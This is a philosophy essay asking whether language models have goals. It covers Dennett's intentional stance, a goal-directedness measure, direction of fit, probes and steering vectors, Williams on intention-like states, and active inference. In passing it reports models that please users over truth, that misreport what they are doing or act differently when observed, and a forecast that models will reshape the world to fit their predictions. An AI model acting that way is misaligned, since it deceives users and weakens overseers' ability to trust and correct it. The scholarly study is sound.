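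But a belief alone does not move anyone to act. Someone who believes a building is on fire will leave it only if they also want to stay alive. People who answer a question usually want to inform or help the person who asked. Frankish sees no reason to attribute such desires to a language model. An observer who takes the intentional stance attributes the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing somebody would meet. So the observer can predict the model's answers well, but the desires that would normally explain them seem implausible.

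Frankish's solution is that the model has just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A single player receives text and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, which means informative, true, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. He compares the model to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by assuming it wants to play chess, without supposing it enjoys chess or hopes to impress anyone. On this account, the model that wrote "Berdychiv" believed this was a good move in the game and was not telling Frankish anything. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

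Parsimony supports this ingenious answer, because if one desire predicts everything, there is no reason to add others. The argument from needs cannot support it, because a language model doesn't need to play the chat game either. Whether one desire is enough is an empirical question, and Goedecke's example suggests that it isn't. The models 4o and o3 both play the chat game, but a user who also knows that one of them is more inclined to please will predict it better. Frankish thinks we should attribute a richer set of desires to people because their talk is connected to a wide range of other behaviour. Companies now let language models edit files and run programs, and the desire to play the chat game doesn't predict which files a model will delete.

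### How to measure whether a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett did not say how well a goal must predict a system's behaviour before the system counts as having that goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a number they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Roughly, it measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by treating every option as equally likely.

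They use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which, and it goes one way. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese. A mouse might want the cheese and still sometimes go the wrong way, so the hypothesis has to allow for different levels of skill. For each average level of success that the mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it ensures that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. Here this gives one prediction for every success rate p: the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, wherever the cheese is. The score uses whichever p predicts the mouse best:

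score = highest average of [log₂ P(actual choice | goal, p) − log₂ (1 / number of options)]

If the system makes several decisions, we add up the expression in brackets over all of them. The log probability is the prediction loss with its sign reversed, except that here a researcher is predicting what the mouse does.

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best fit is p = 1. The goal then gives each actual choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, while a uniform guess gives it a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −1. The score is the difference, 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.

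For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best p is 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, and the score is −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues report 0.69 and 0.19 for these two mice because they use natural logarithms. One unit on their scale is about 1.44 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average log₂ probability, given the goal | Score in bits |
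| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.47 | 0.53 |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, though they mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 1 bit for the goal of ending up on the left. So a score always applies to a system and a proposed goal together.

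When the goal is unknown, software can search through many candidates and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a target in one corner. They widened the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best possible behaviour each time. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. The score from the search stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and "reach those squares" predicted its behaviour better than "reach any part of the target". The goal that best predicts a system can therefore differ from the goal it was optimised for. This gives people who accept Dennett's definition a further reason not to infer a base model's goal from its training objective.

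Suppose that the story in which the butler did it has ten clues and two suspects, the butler and the gardener. If the language model makes each clue point to the butler with a probability of 80 per cent, the goal of incriminating the butler as often as possible scores 0.28 bits per clue, or 2.8 bits for the whole story. But this works only because someone decided to look at the clues and ignore all the other words. If every token counts as a choice and any preference about tokens counts as a possible goal, one can always find the goal of writing exactly the tokens that the model writes. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B would then get the highest possible score, which is log₂ of its vocabulary size, or about 17 bits, for every token, whether it wrote a sonnet or gibberish. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful.

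### Goals that fit everything

"Predict the next token" causes a similar problem. With greedy decoding, a base model always writes its own top prediction, so the hypothesis that it aims to predict the next token fits whatever it does. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, next-token prediction seems to be the model's goal in every case.

Frankish has a good reply. The hypothesis fits every answer about Balzac but predicts none of them until we also attribute to the model very detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow which. Identifying those beliefs would take about as much work as predicting the model's answers from its design. In Lederman and Mahowald's terms, the hypothesis is accurate but hard to use.

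For base models, though, prediction may sometimes be the more useful goal to attribute. As Goedecke notes, a base model that receives a question may continue with more questions instead of an answer. Someone who assumed that the model wanted to help would expect an answer, while someone who asked which text was likely to come next would be less surprised. The second observer would still have to work out what to expect mostly by thinking about what people write.

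Different goals can also fit the same behaviour. A chatbot that gives polite, correct answers might be aiming to help users, to please them or to win high ratings. Such goals can often be told apart by finding a situation in which they would lead to different actions, such as a user who would be pleased to hear something false. Dennett doubted that this always works. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over many years, but they make different mistakes, and they sometimes disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Each observer treats their own failures as noise, and neither does better overall. Dennett thought that in such a case there might be no further fact about which of them had found her real beliefs. This is a serious problem for the view. If two goals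 predict a language model equally well and one of them is harmful, people will want to know which one it has, but on Dennett's account there might be no fact about that.

### Thermostats

The best-known objection is that if predictive success is enough, thermostats have goals. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by assuming that it wants to keep the room at 20 degrees and turns on the heating when it believes the room is too cold. Dennett was willing to say something like this, but he warned against attributing more than the behaviour supports. A thermostat would do the same in a fish tank, because it cannot distinguish a room from anything else. In Frankish's paraphrase of Dennett, it therefore believes only that "the something is too something".

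Dennett also advised against taking the intentional stance unless it gives predictions that the other stances cannot feasibly give. This rule might exclude thermostats, since anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behaviour from its design. But the rule is awkward as a test of whether something has goals, because a language model would lose its goals once an engineer worked out how to predict it from its design. Counting thermostats as having goals, and treating having goals as a matter of degree, fits better with *Real Patterns*, in which Dennett argues that a pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it.

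On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off scores at most one bit per decision, while a chess player with 32 legal moves can score up to five. The thermostat also has only one way of warming the room, so it can't close the windows if the boiler breaks. The claim that a language model has a goal in this sense is modest, and becomes interesting only if it includes how many obstacles the model can get around.

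### Whether such measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think the problem is more fundamental than too many things having goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they find problems both in tests based on behaviour and in tests based on internal states.

For behaviour, they ask what the mouse in the grid wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and one can always describe a goal more specifically. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that random and optimal behaviour lead to the same result. This case is less of a problem than they suggest. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 if the mouse's choices don't affect the outcome, which seems right, because such choices are no evidence about what the mouse wants. Their case of two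 mice racing for the same cheese is more serious. The best move for each mouse now depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other may be bluffing. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, and language models that deal with people face a much more complicated situation than the two mice do.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about language models, however, because the classifier had to compare the raw weights of hundreds of separately trained networks, and two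 networks can have very different weights and still compute the same thing. Researchers who study language models usually train a probe on the hidden states of a single network while it runs.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, and that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents. They suggest watching realistic simulations of several interacting agents for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have intentions.

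They are right that the researcher chooses which goal and which options to consider, but the researcher doesn't then get to choose the result. A mouse that picks its direction by chance will not score 1 bit for getting cheese. Dennett accepted that the choice between two patterns may be up to the observer, but still held that both patterns are real. So the argument is stronger against people who expect a measurement to reveal a system's one true goal than against Dennett, who didn't expect that.

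### What this view implies about hidden states

On Dennett's view, a desire is a pattern in what a whole system does, so no vector in a language model could be a goal, just as no single nerve cell in a thirsty animal is its desire to drink. Frankish stresses that the beliefs and desires he attributes to ChatGPT need not be explicitly encoded anywhere in it. A hidden state that carries information about later words could help explain why the model behaves as if it had a goal, but the goal would belong to the whole system. Other philosophers require a goal to be an internal state that represents something and affects behaviour in the right way.

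On this view, a goal can still have effects and is more than a way of speaking. Dennett gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window, which would attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. To predict the size of the crowd, we need to know what passers-by will believe when they see the sign, not what colour the letters are. He thinks this makes the belief a cause in the ordinary sense, whatever is happening in each person's brain.

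Some researchers who start from the intentional stance still give internal states a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for a system to have a belief, but not necessary. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states. They see a practical advantage in this, because a goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may fail in new ones, and the network's internal workings might show in advance which goal will still predict behaviour there.

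Dennett discussed a similar case, that of Ella. In the last seconds before she acts, a close look at the details would favour one observer over the other. But that observer would no longer be taking the intentional stance, since looking at such details means taking the design stance or the physical stance. A researcher who finds the butler's guilt encoded in a vector on the first page has likewise left the intentional stance. The vector may allow a better prediction of the ending than the intentional stance does, without being what Dennett meant by a goal.

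Suppose two language models both usually make the butler guilty, but one has such a vector and the other just follows the clues already on the page. If they behaved alike in every situation, Dennett would have to attribute the same goal to both. Planting clues against the gardener would probably make them behave differently, but an observer who saw only uninterrupted stories could miss the difference.

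## The view that a goal is an internal state with a particular job

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief or a desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right causes and effects. If two language models behaved alike but only one had a vector encoding the butler's guilt, representationalists would disagree with Dennett and say that only that model could have the goal of making the butler guilty.

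To count as a goal, the vector would still have to do more than represent the butler's guilt. A reader who guesses the ending on the first page and the novelist who planned it both have states that represent his guilt, but only the novelist's state is a goal.

### Direction of fit

Anscombe (1957) explained this kind of difference in *Intention* with a story that Frost (2012) quotes in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town buying the things on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the list and the detective's record match. But if the man has "butter" on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. He can correct it by going back to the shop, but not by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine,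 the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word.

Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's record because it ought to match the world. A desire or intention is like the shopper's list because the person who has it tries to make the world match it.

Anscombe also asked how an expression of intention differs from a prediction. "I'm going to miss the party" could be either. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson explains that her test was whether the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This test is hard to use on a language model. A chatbot will readily give reasons for what it is about to write, but those reasons are more text and might not describe what causes the text that follows.

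What happens after a mismatch is more informative. Suppose a vector encodes the butler's guilt, but sampling happens to produce a sentence in which the police find a bloody glove in the gardener's shed. If the vector changes to encode the gardener's guilt, it is like the detective's record. If it stays the same and causes the model to write that the butler hid the glove there, it is like the shopper's list.

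Frost considers direction of fit a "hopeless" idea because the two directions are not mirror images. A false belief is itself a mistake, but when the shopper buys margarine, the mistake is in the purchase, not in his intention to buy butter. Frost concludes that the proper counterpart of a belief is an action, which can succeed or fail, and that standards of correctness are part of what beliefs and actions are. If Frost is right, seeing which side of a mismatch changes could be evidence of a goal, but it would not tell us what makes something a goal. This is a problem for a complete theory of the mind, but it matters less for deciding whether the vector is more like a record or a list, unless there is reason to think that no standard of success could apply to a machine.

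### Tests for a goal state

What a goal causes someone to do depends on their beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be inclined to do whatever would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be inclined to do whatever would satisfy your desires if that belief were true. For example, a woman who wants to catch a train and wrongly believes it leaves from platform 2 will run to platform 2.

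*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what an intention does once someone has formed it. On this account, an intention poses the problem of how to carry it out and rules out other intentions that would conflict with it. The person also keeps track of whether their attempts are succeeding. The *Primer* distinguishes intending from wanting, since people often intend to exercise without wanting to. "Goal" can cover both, so a test for goals should not require every feature of an intention.

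From these accounts we can put together five tests for whether an internal state is a goal:

1. It represents an outcome.
2. It causes steps towards that outcome.
3. The steps change when circumstances change.
4. The system corrects for disturbances along the way.
5. The state works together with separate information about the world.

| Test | Forecast of rain | Thermostat set to 20 degrees | Woman catching a train |
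| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Represents an outcome | Yes | Yes, in a minimal sense | Yes |
| Causes steps towards it | No | Yes, it turns on the heating | Yes, she sets off for the station |
| Steps change with circumstances | No | Only between on and off | Yes, she leaves earlier if she has to walk |
| Corrects for disturbances | No | Yes, if heating is enough | Yes, she runs if her bicycle gets a puncture |
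| Works with separate information | No | Yes, the thermometer reading | Yes, her beliefs about the timetable |

A rain forecast is based on plenty of information about the world, but that information isn't used to choose steps towards rain. If the day stays dry, the forecasters change the forecast. A forecast that petrol will run out may cause a shortage by sending drivers to the pumps. But if the drivers stay calm, the forecast includes no process for finding another way to empty the pumps. So a prediction that causes its own fulfilment is not necessarily a goal. This matters for language models because their predictions affect what they write.

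The thermostat does surprisingly well on the five tests. It has a simple version of Stalnaker's pair, since the setting and the thermometer reading are separate. When they differ, the heating changes the room's temperature and not the setting. Someone who accepts the tests should probably say that the thermostat has a very limited goal, which is close to what Dennett said. Unlike Dennett, a representationalist can identify the goal as the setting on the dial. A representationalist who finds it absurd that a thermostat has a goal could adopt a stricter definition of representation, which the dial doesn't meet.

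These tests also suggest experiments on the vector that encodes the butler's guilt. Researchers could remove it and check whether the clues against him disappear. They could move the story from a country house to a ship and check whether the vector now leads to clues that make sense at sea. The bloody glove in the gardener's shed would show whether the model corrects for disturbances. To test whether the vector works with separate information, they could look for another vector that encodes the fact that the butler has a key to the study. If they changed only that fact, a model with the goal of making him guilty might have him break a window instead. (Anyone who denies that belief and desire are distinct would not accept this last test as a requirement.)

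### Whether language models have such states

Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. A state should carry information about what it represents, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

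Their main example is Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of hidden states, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This alone did not show that the model represented the board, because a probe might have computed the position from a list of moves stored in the hidden state. So the researchers changed the hidden state to encode a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position, which is good evidence that the model used the position encoded in its hidden state.

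However, a representation of the board is only the belief half of Stalnaker's pair, because a player who wants to lose needs the same picture of the board as one who wants to win. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention evidence that the Othello model computes moves from positions using thousands of narrow rules. They suggest this may make it less like a system that pursues a goal by applying a few general principles.

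In asking whether language models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a language model behave very differently. If a woman set off for the station when a friend said "your train leaves soon" but went back to bed when the friend said "your train is leaving soon", we would doubt that she was trying to catch it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. It threatens the claim on a representationalist view too, since a state that does not steadily guide behaviour may not have the effects a desire must have.

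They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a model playing chess may have the goal of winning and no goal involving poetry, even if it writes poetry for someone else the next day. This explains differences between conversations about different things, but it is less convincing when two conversations differ only in the wording of the same request. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the outputs. This could be true, but "pleasing the user", like "predicting the next token", fits almost any answer until we say what would please a particular user.

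Goldstein and Levinstein also take some results from experiments on games as a sign that language models can use game theory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more when it had previously played the person receiving the offer. But such results could equally be examples of instability, since having played the other role does not change what the proposer stands to gain.

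Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, are better evidence. They often write a plan, divide the task into parts, run tests and try something else when a test fails. This looks like finding steps towards an outcome and correcting for disturbances. Goldstein and Levinstein call it striking evidence but give three reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the training that makes a model helpful may produce only shallow habits that depend on the prompt.

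The objection that the user sets the goal is weak. In Anscombe's story, the list has the same relation to the shopping whether the man wrote it or his wife gave it to him. An employee who tries to finish a report because the boss asked for it still has the goal of finishing it. A goal also doesn't have to last long, since the woman's goal of catching the 8.15 will be gone by 8.20. The worry about shallow habits is more serious, because a collection of habits might produce each step of a task without any state that represents the finished program.

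Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions is inconclusive. They think the question should become easier for representationalists to answer, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a language model but not inside a person.

### Williams on intentions

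The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared particular hidden states with human intentions in a paper called *Intention-like representations in language models?*. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, he describes five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

- Directive function: an intention serves to bring the world into line with what it represents.
- Distality: an intention can concern the distant future, like a young person's intention to retire at 65.
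- Abstraction: an intention can leave details open, like the intention to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: an intention settles on one option and tends to last unless there is a good reason to reconsider.
- Planning: an intention to go on holiday leads to further intentions, such as buying tickets, and rules out plans that conflict with it.

Williams does not offer these features as a definition. He thinks a state can have some of them and lack others, and that saying which ones it has may then be more informative than insisting on a yes-or-no answer.

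One of his candidates is the function vector. If a language model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it will probably continue with "down". Researchers found a vector that helps cause this behaviour. When they added it to the model's hidden state as the model processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), write that function vectors seem to have the same direction of fit as intentions and may play part of their role in guiding action.

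The function vector makes the model produce an output that depends on the word it receives. A switch that changes a translation device's output from French to Spanish does the same. The switch selects a procedure, but we wouldn't say it represents an outcome the device tries to reach. To show that a function vector is more like a goal than a switch, researchers would need to interfere with the task and find that the vector helps the model complete it another way.

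Williams also points out that a vector's direction of fit may depend on what the model is doing at the time. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. While it reads "rich, poor, young, old", a vector for opposites may work like the detective's record and just describe what these pairs have in common. Once the model starts writing, the same vector works like the shopper's list and causes the model to produce an opposite.

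His other candidates are "output features", parts of the hidden state that make a particular output more likely. They include the representations of rhyme words that Claude forms before starting a line of verse. Williams considers the evidence for planning fairly strong, because a representation of "rabbit" at the end of one line affects the next line's earlier words as well as its last word.

But these states may not have the function of directing what the model writes. A thing's function can mean its role in a larger system or, more strictly, what it is there for. In the stricter sense, a heart's function is to pump blood because doing so helped animals survive. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives hidden states a function in much the same way, since it keeps weights that reduce the loss. Williams asks whether prediction training could give a state the function of directing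 text, since the model only predicts text that others have written. A representation of "rabbit" can help the model predict that word in a poem but cannot cause the word to appear there. The state's ability to direct the model's own writing may then be only a useful side effect.

This argument is strong for base models, but it does not apply to training that scores the text a model writes. Such training could preserve a state because of what that state causes the model to write. Williams therefore allows that some language models may have states with a directive function in the strict sense, while others have states that only play that role. For predicting what a model will write, the role a state plays matters more than how the state arose.

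Williams finds that Claude's states differ most from human intentions in commitment. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude represents several possible endings for the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit", and several of these affect what it writes. A person may want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but once they intend to eat the cake, they have chosen between the two. Claude does not seem to have chosen between the rhymes. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the overall result is "mixed": language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ways.

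Failing to choose between "rabbit" and "habit" is a reason not to call either state an intention, but a weaker reason not to call them goals, because people can have several competing goals. Claude might also be committed to something more general, such as ending the line with a rhyme for "grab it", just as a shopper can be determined to buy butter before choosing a brand. Williams describes evidence of a state for producing a rhyme that activates the states for particular words. This fits the possibility of a more general commitment, but one would still have to test whether the general state is as stable as commitment requires.

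### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to listing the features of a mental state and then looking for an internal state that has them. They argue that different mental states can pass the same tests, and that we can distinguish them only by observing behaviour in many situations.

For instance, a lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent and plan everything she says in court accordingly, without believing it. Her acceptance guides her behaviour and fits with other things she accepts, just as a belief would. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does outside the courtroom, or when the practical stakes change. A probe that distinguishes sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false might be detecting either belief or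 acceptance. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two.

Williams's argument about commitment faces a similar problem. People often leave themselves a fallback. A woman who is determined to catch the 8.15 may still walk to the station along the bus route, in case she misses it. The bus affects which streets she takes, but this does not mean she is undecided. Likewise, the influence of "habit" on Claude's line might show that Claude has a fallback.

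Friedman and Duede support their general point with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they applied signals like those from prey, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

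This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but not against the view that goals are internal states. If a goal is a state with a particular job, we can identify it only by seeing that job done. Most of the five tests already require this, since they concern the steps the system takes and how these change. Altering a vector and examining the resulting text also tests behaviour, in a situation that nobody could create just by changing the prompt.

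Such experiments could also help show whether "habit" is a Plan B or a competitor to "rabbit". If it is only a fallback, the model should end the line with "habit" when something prevents it from writing "rabbit", and rarely otherwise. If the two words are competing, the model should sometimes choose "habit" even when nothing prevents "rabbit". Williams gives an illustration in which a model ends the poem with "rabbit" in seven out of ten runs and with other words in the rest. Results like this would favour competition because, although a random draw makes the final choice, the network itself has given the other words a substantial probability.

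Behaviour alone also has limits as evidence. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that language models often give misleading accounts of what they are doing, and that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. In either case, evidence from inside the model could help decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

Friedman and Duede think many practical questions can be answered without research on internal states, though they do not want to abandon that research. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked language models about political and moral questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether the models picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices often shifted. Anyone who uses a language model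 for a long task would want to know this, whatever is happening inside it. But we cannot tell from this result whether the model acquired a new goal or kept an old one and changed its beliefs about how to achieve it.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to both vary the situation and examine the hidden state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that does both, and applies it to a language model that moves through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. In such a grid, a researcher could block the shortest path and see whether the model finds another. The researcher could also change only the part of the hidden state that encodes the model's position. If the model then moves in a direction that would be right from the false position, it has a mistaken belief and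 an unchanged goal, like the woman who runs to the wrong platform.

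## The view that some predictions are goals

The woman who runs to the wrong platform has a false belief about where her train leaves and a desire to catch it. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, explains action without a separate desire. An organism predicts the sensations it would have if things went well for it, and then moves to make the prediction come true. The Hacker News commenter suggested that a model's "long term predictions amount to a kind of goal." If active inference is right, that description is true of animals at least.

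### How a prediction could raise an arm

When a man raises his arm, his motor cortex sends signals down his spinal cord. Neuroscientists traditionally call these signals commands. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argued in *Predictions not commands* that they are predictions of what he will feel from his muscles and joints.

Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how a prediction from the brain moves the arm. Sensors in each muscle signal its length and how fast that length is changing. In the spinal cord, this signal meets the prediction, and the two cancel out if they match. If they don't, the difference excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. The contraction changes the signal, and the arm keeps moving until the signal matches the prediction. So the reflex works like a thermostat, with the prediction as the setting.

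At the start, though, the prediction is false. The arm is still down, and the man's muscles and joints supply plenty of evidence of this. An ordinary prediction would give way, as when he expects sunshine, sees rain and stops expecting sunshine. What happens in such a conflict depends on precision, which is how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. In the simplest case, the brain averages the prediction and the evidence, weighting each by its precision:

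estimated angle = (p × predicted angle + s × sensed angle) / (p + s)

Here p is the precision of the prediction and s is the precision of the senses. Say the predicted angle of the arm is 90 degrees and the sensed angle is 0. If p is nine times s, the estimate is 81 degrees, and the reflex still has most of the predicted movement to carry out. If s is nine times p, the estimate is 9 degrees and the arm hardly moves.

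Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, proposed that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence during a movement. They simulated a subject who believes he is producing a force with his body. When the simulation reduced the weight of the sensory evidence, he produced the force. When it reduced the weight much less, he correctly concluded that nothing was happening, and the movement failed.

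People do seem to feel their own actions less. If someone presses on a volunteer and asks her to reproduce the force on herself, she presses harder with her own finger than when she operates a robot that presses for her. An older explanation is that the brain subtracts the sensations it expects its own commands to cause. Brown and colleagues reply that people who are moving also become less sensitive to unpredictable touches from an experimenter. This is good evidence that the brain turns down sensation in general during movement, but weaker evidence that it does so to protect a false prediction.

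In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) asked Kulveit, an AI researcher, why a man who predicts that he will see his hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of a hand holding a cup. Kulveit first answered that a convincing enough picture is rarely available. He then said that the difference between perceiving and acting lies at the edge of the body. The brain could send the same kind of prediction to a light receptor in the eye and to a muscle, but the receptor can only signal a mismatch, while the muscle can also remove it by contracting.

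An organism also needs something to make it predict a raised arm in the first place. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an agent starts by supposing that it has achieved its goals, then works out which actions would have been most probable if it had. The goals come from what Kulveit calls "fixed priors", such as a prediction of normal body temperature that evolution built in and that doesn't change however cold the body gets. A person who grows up with this prediction learns that he usually wears a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside. On a cold day, he therefore predicts that he will be wearing a sweater, and so that he will pick one up.

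### Whether these predictions replace desires

The philosopher Colin Klein argues against this view in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018). He discusses the "dark room problem", which is that an organism that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could shut itself in a dark room, predict darkness and always be right. Klein argues that the proposed solutions either conflict with the evidence or require impossibly large computations. In a note, he also calls it absurd to suppose that we move towards a goal state because we hallucinate it.

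Fixed priors are the usual answer to the dark room problem. An organism that cannot stop predicting a full stomach will have to leave the room to eat. But Klein raised a further problem in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum summarise in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist evidence, or a long thirsty walk without a drink would make her stop expecting to drink. Yet she has to drop it at once when she learns that the water is contaminated. One could add "unless the water is contaminated", but the prediction would need a huge number of such exceptions. If she instead has a separate desire for tap water, she can lose that desire without changing her beliefs about her habits.

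Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive theories of the mind, replied to such worries in *Beyond desire?*. As Junker and colleagues present his view, desires are predictions about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and their power to motivate us comes from their precision relative to other predictions. So the man raising his arm predicts how it would feel to have it up, and this prediction outweighs the evidence that it is down. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, a more recent defence, adds that feelings help shift precision from one prediction to another as circumstances change. Disgust at the contaminated water could then weaken the prediction of drinking it. This helps with Klein's example, but a process that strengthens or weakens predictions according to how good or bad their outcomes would be is hard to distinguish from a desire.

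Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire at once. Giving more weight, or precision, to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a single state can't both record where a man's hand is now and represent his wish to have it round a mug. But people reaching for a mug do keep track of their hand, and they correct the movement if something knocks it off course. Yon and colleagues also mention people with drug addictions, who may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel an urge to do things they believe will have no effect.

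Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have often been discussing different theories under one name. The older theory relies on stubborn predictions such as the full stomach, and it really does without desires. In a newer one, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent gives each possible plan a score and tends to choose plans with low scores:

score of a plan = expected ambiguity + risk

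Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent followed the plan. Risk is how far the plan's expected results are from the agent's "preferred outcomes", which the theory represents as a probability distribution over later observations. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue and correctly learns to expect blue everywhere. Its preference for red does not change, because the model stores preferences separately from beliefs and updates the two by different rules.

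A textbook by Friston and colleagues nevertheless describes the preference as a belief about what the agent expects to do. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this mathematics means only a probability distribution, which can serve as a belief or a desire depending on how the rest of the system uses it. This seems right, because the agent still prefers red after learning that there is none. The newer theory therefore still includes desires, but in different notation.

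Neuroscientists have not settled whether brains work in either of these ways. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists find the predictive account of perception fairly uncontroversial but dispute its extension to action. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks that the ambitious form of the theory, which covers more than perception, is probably a mistake. But a machine could work this way even if no animal does.

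### Language models as predictors that act

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents. Training resembles perception, because the model changes to predict the text better, while the text stays the same. The model's outputs resemble actions, because people publish them, carry out plans they contain and feed them into other software. Some of the results end up in the text that developers use to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues see the slowness of this loop as the main difference from an animal. A person sees their hand move at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that faster loops would lead models to change the world to match their own predictions.

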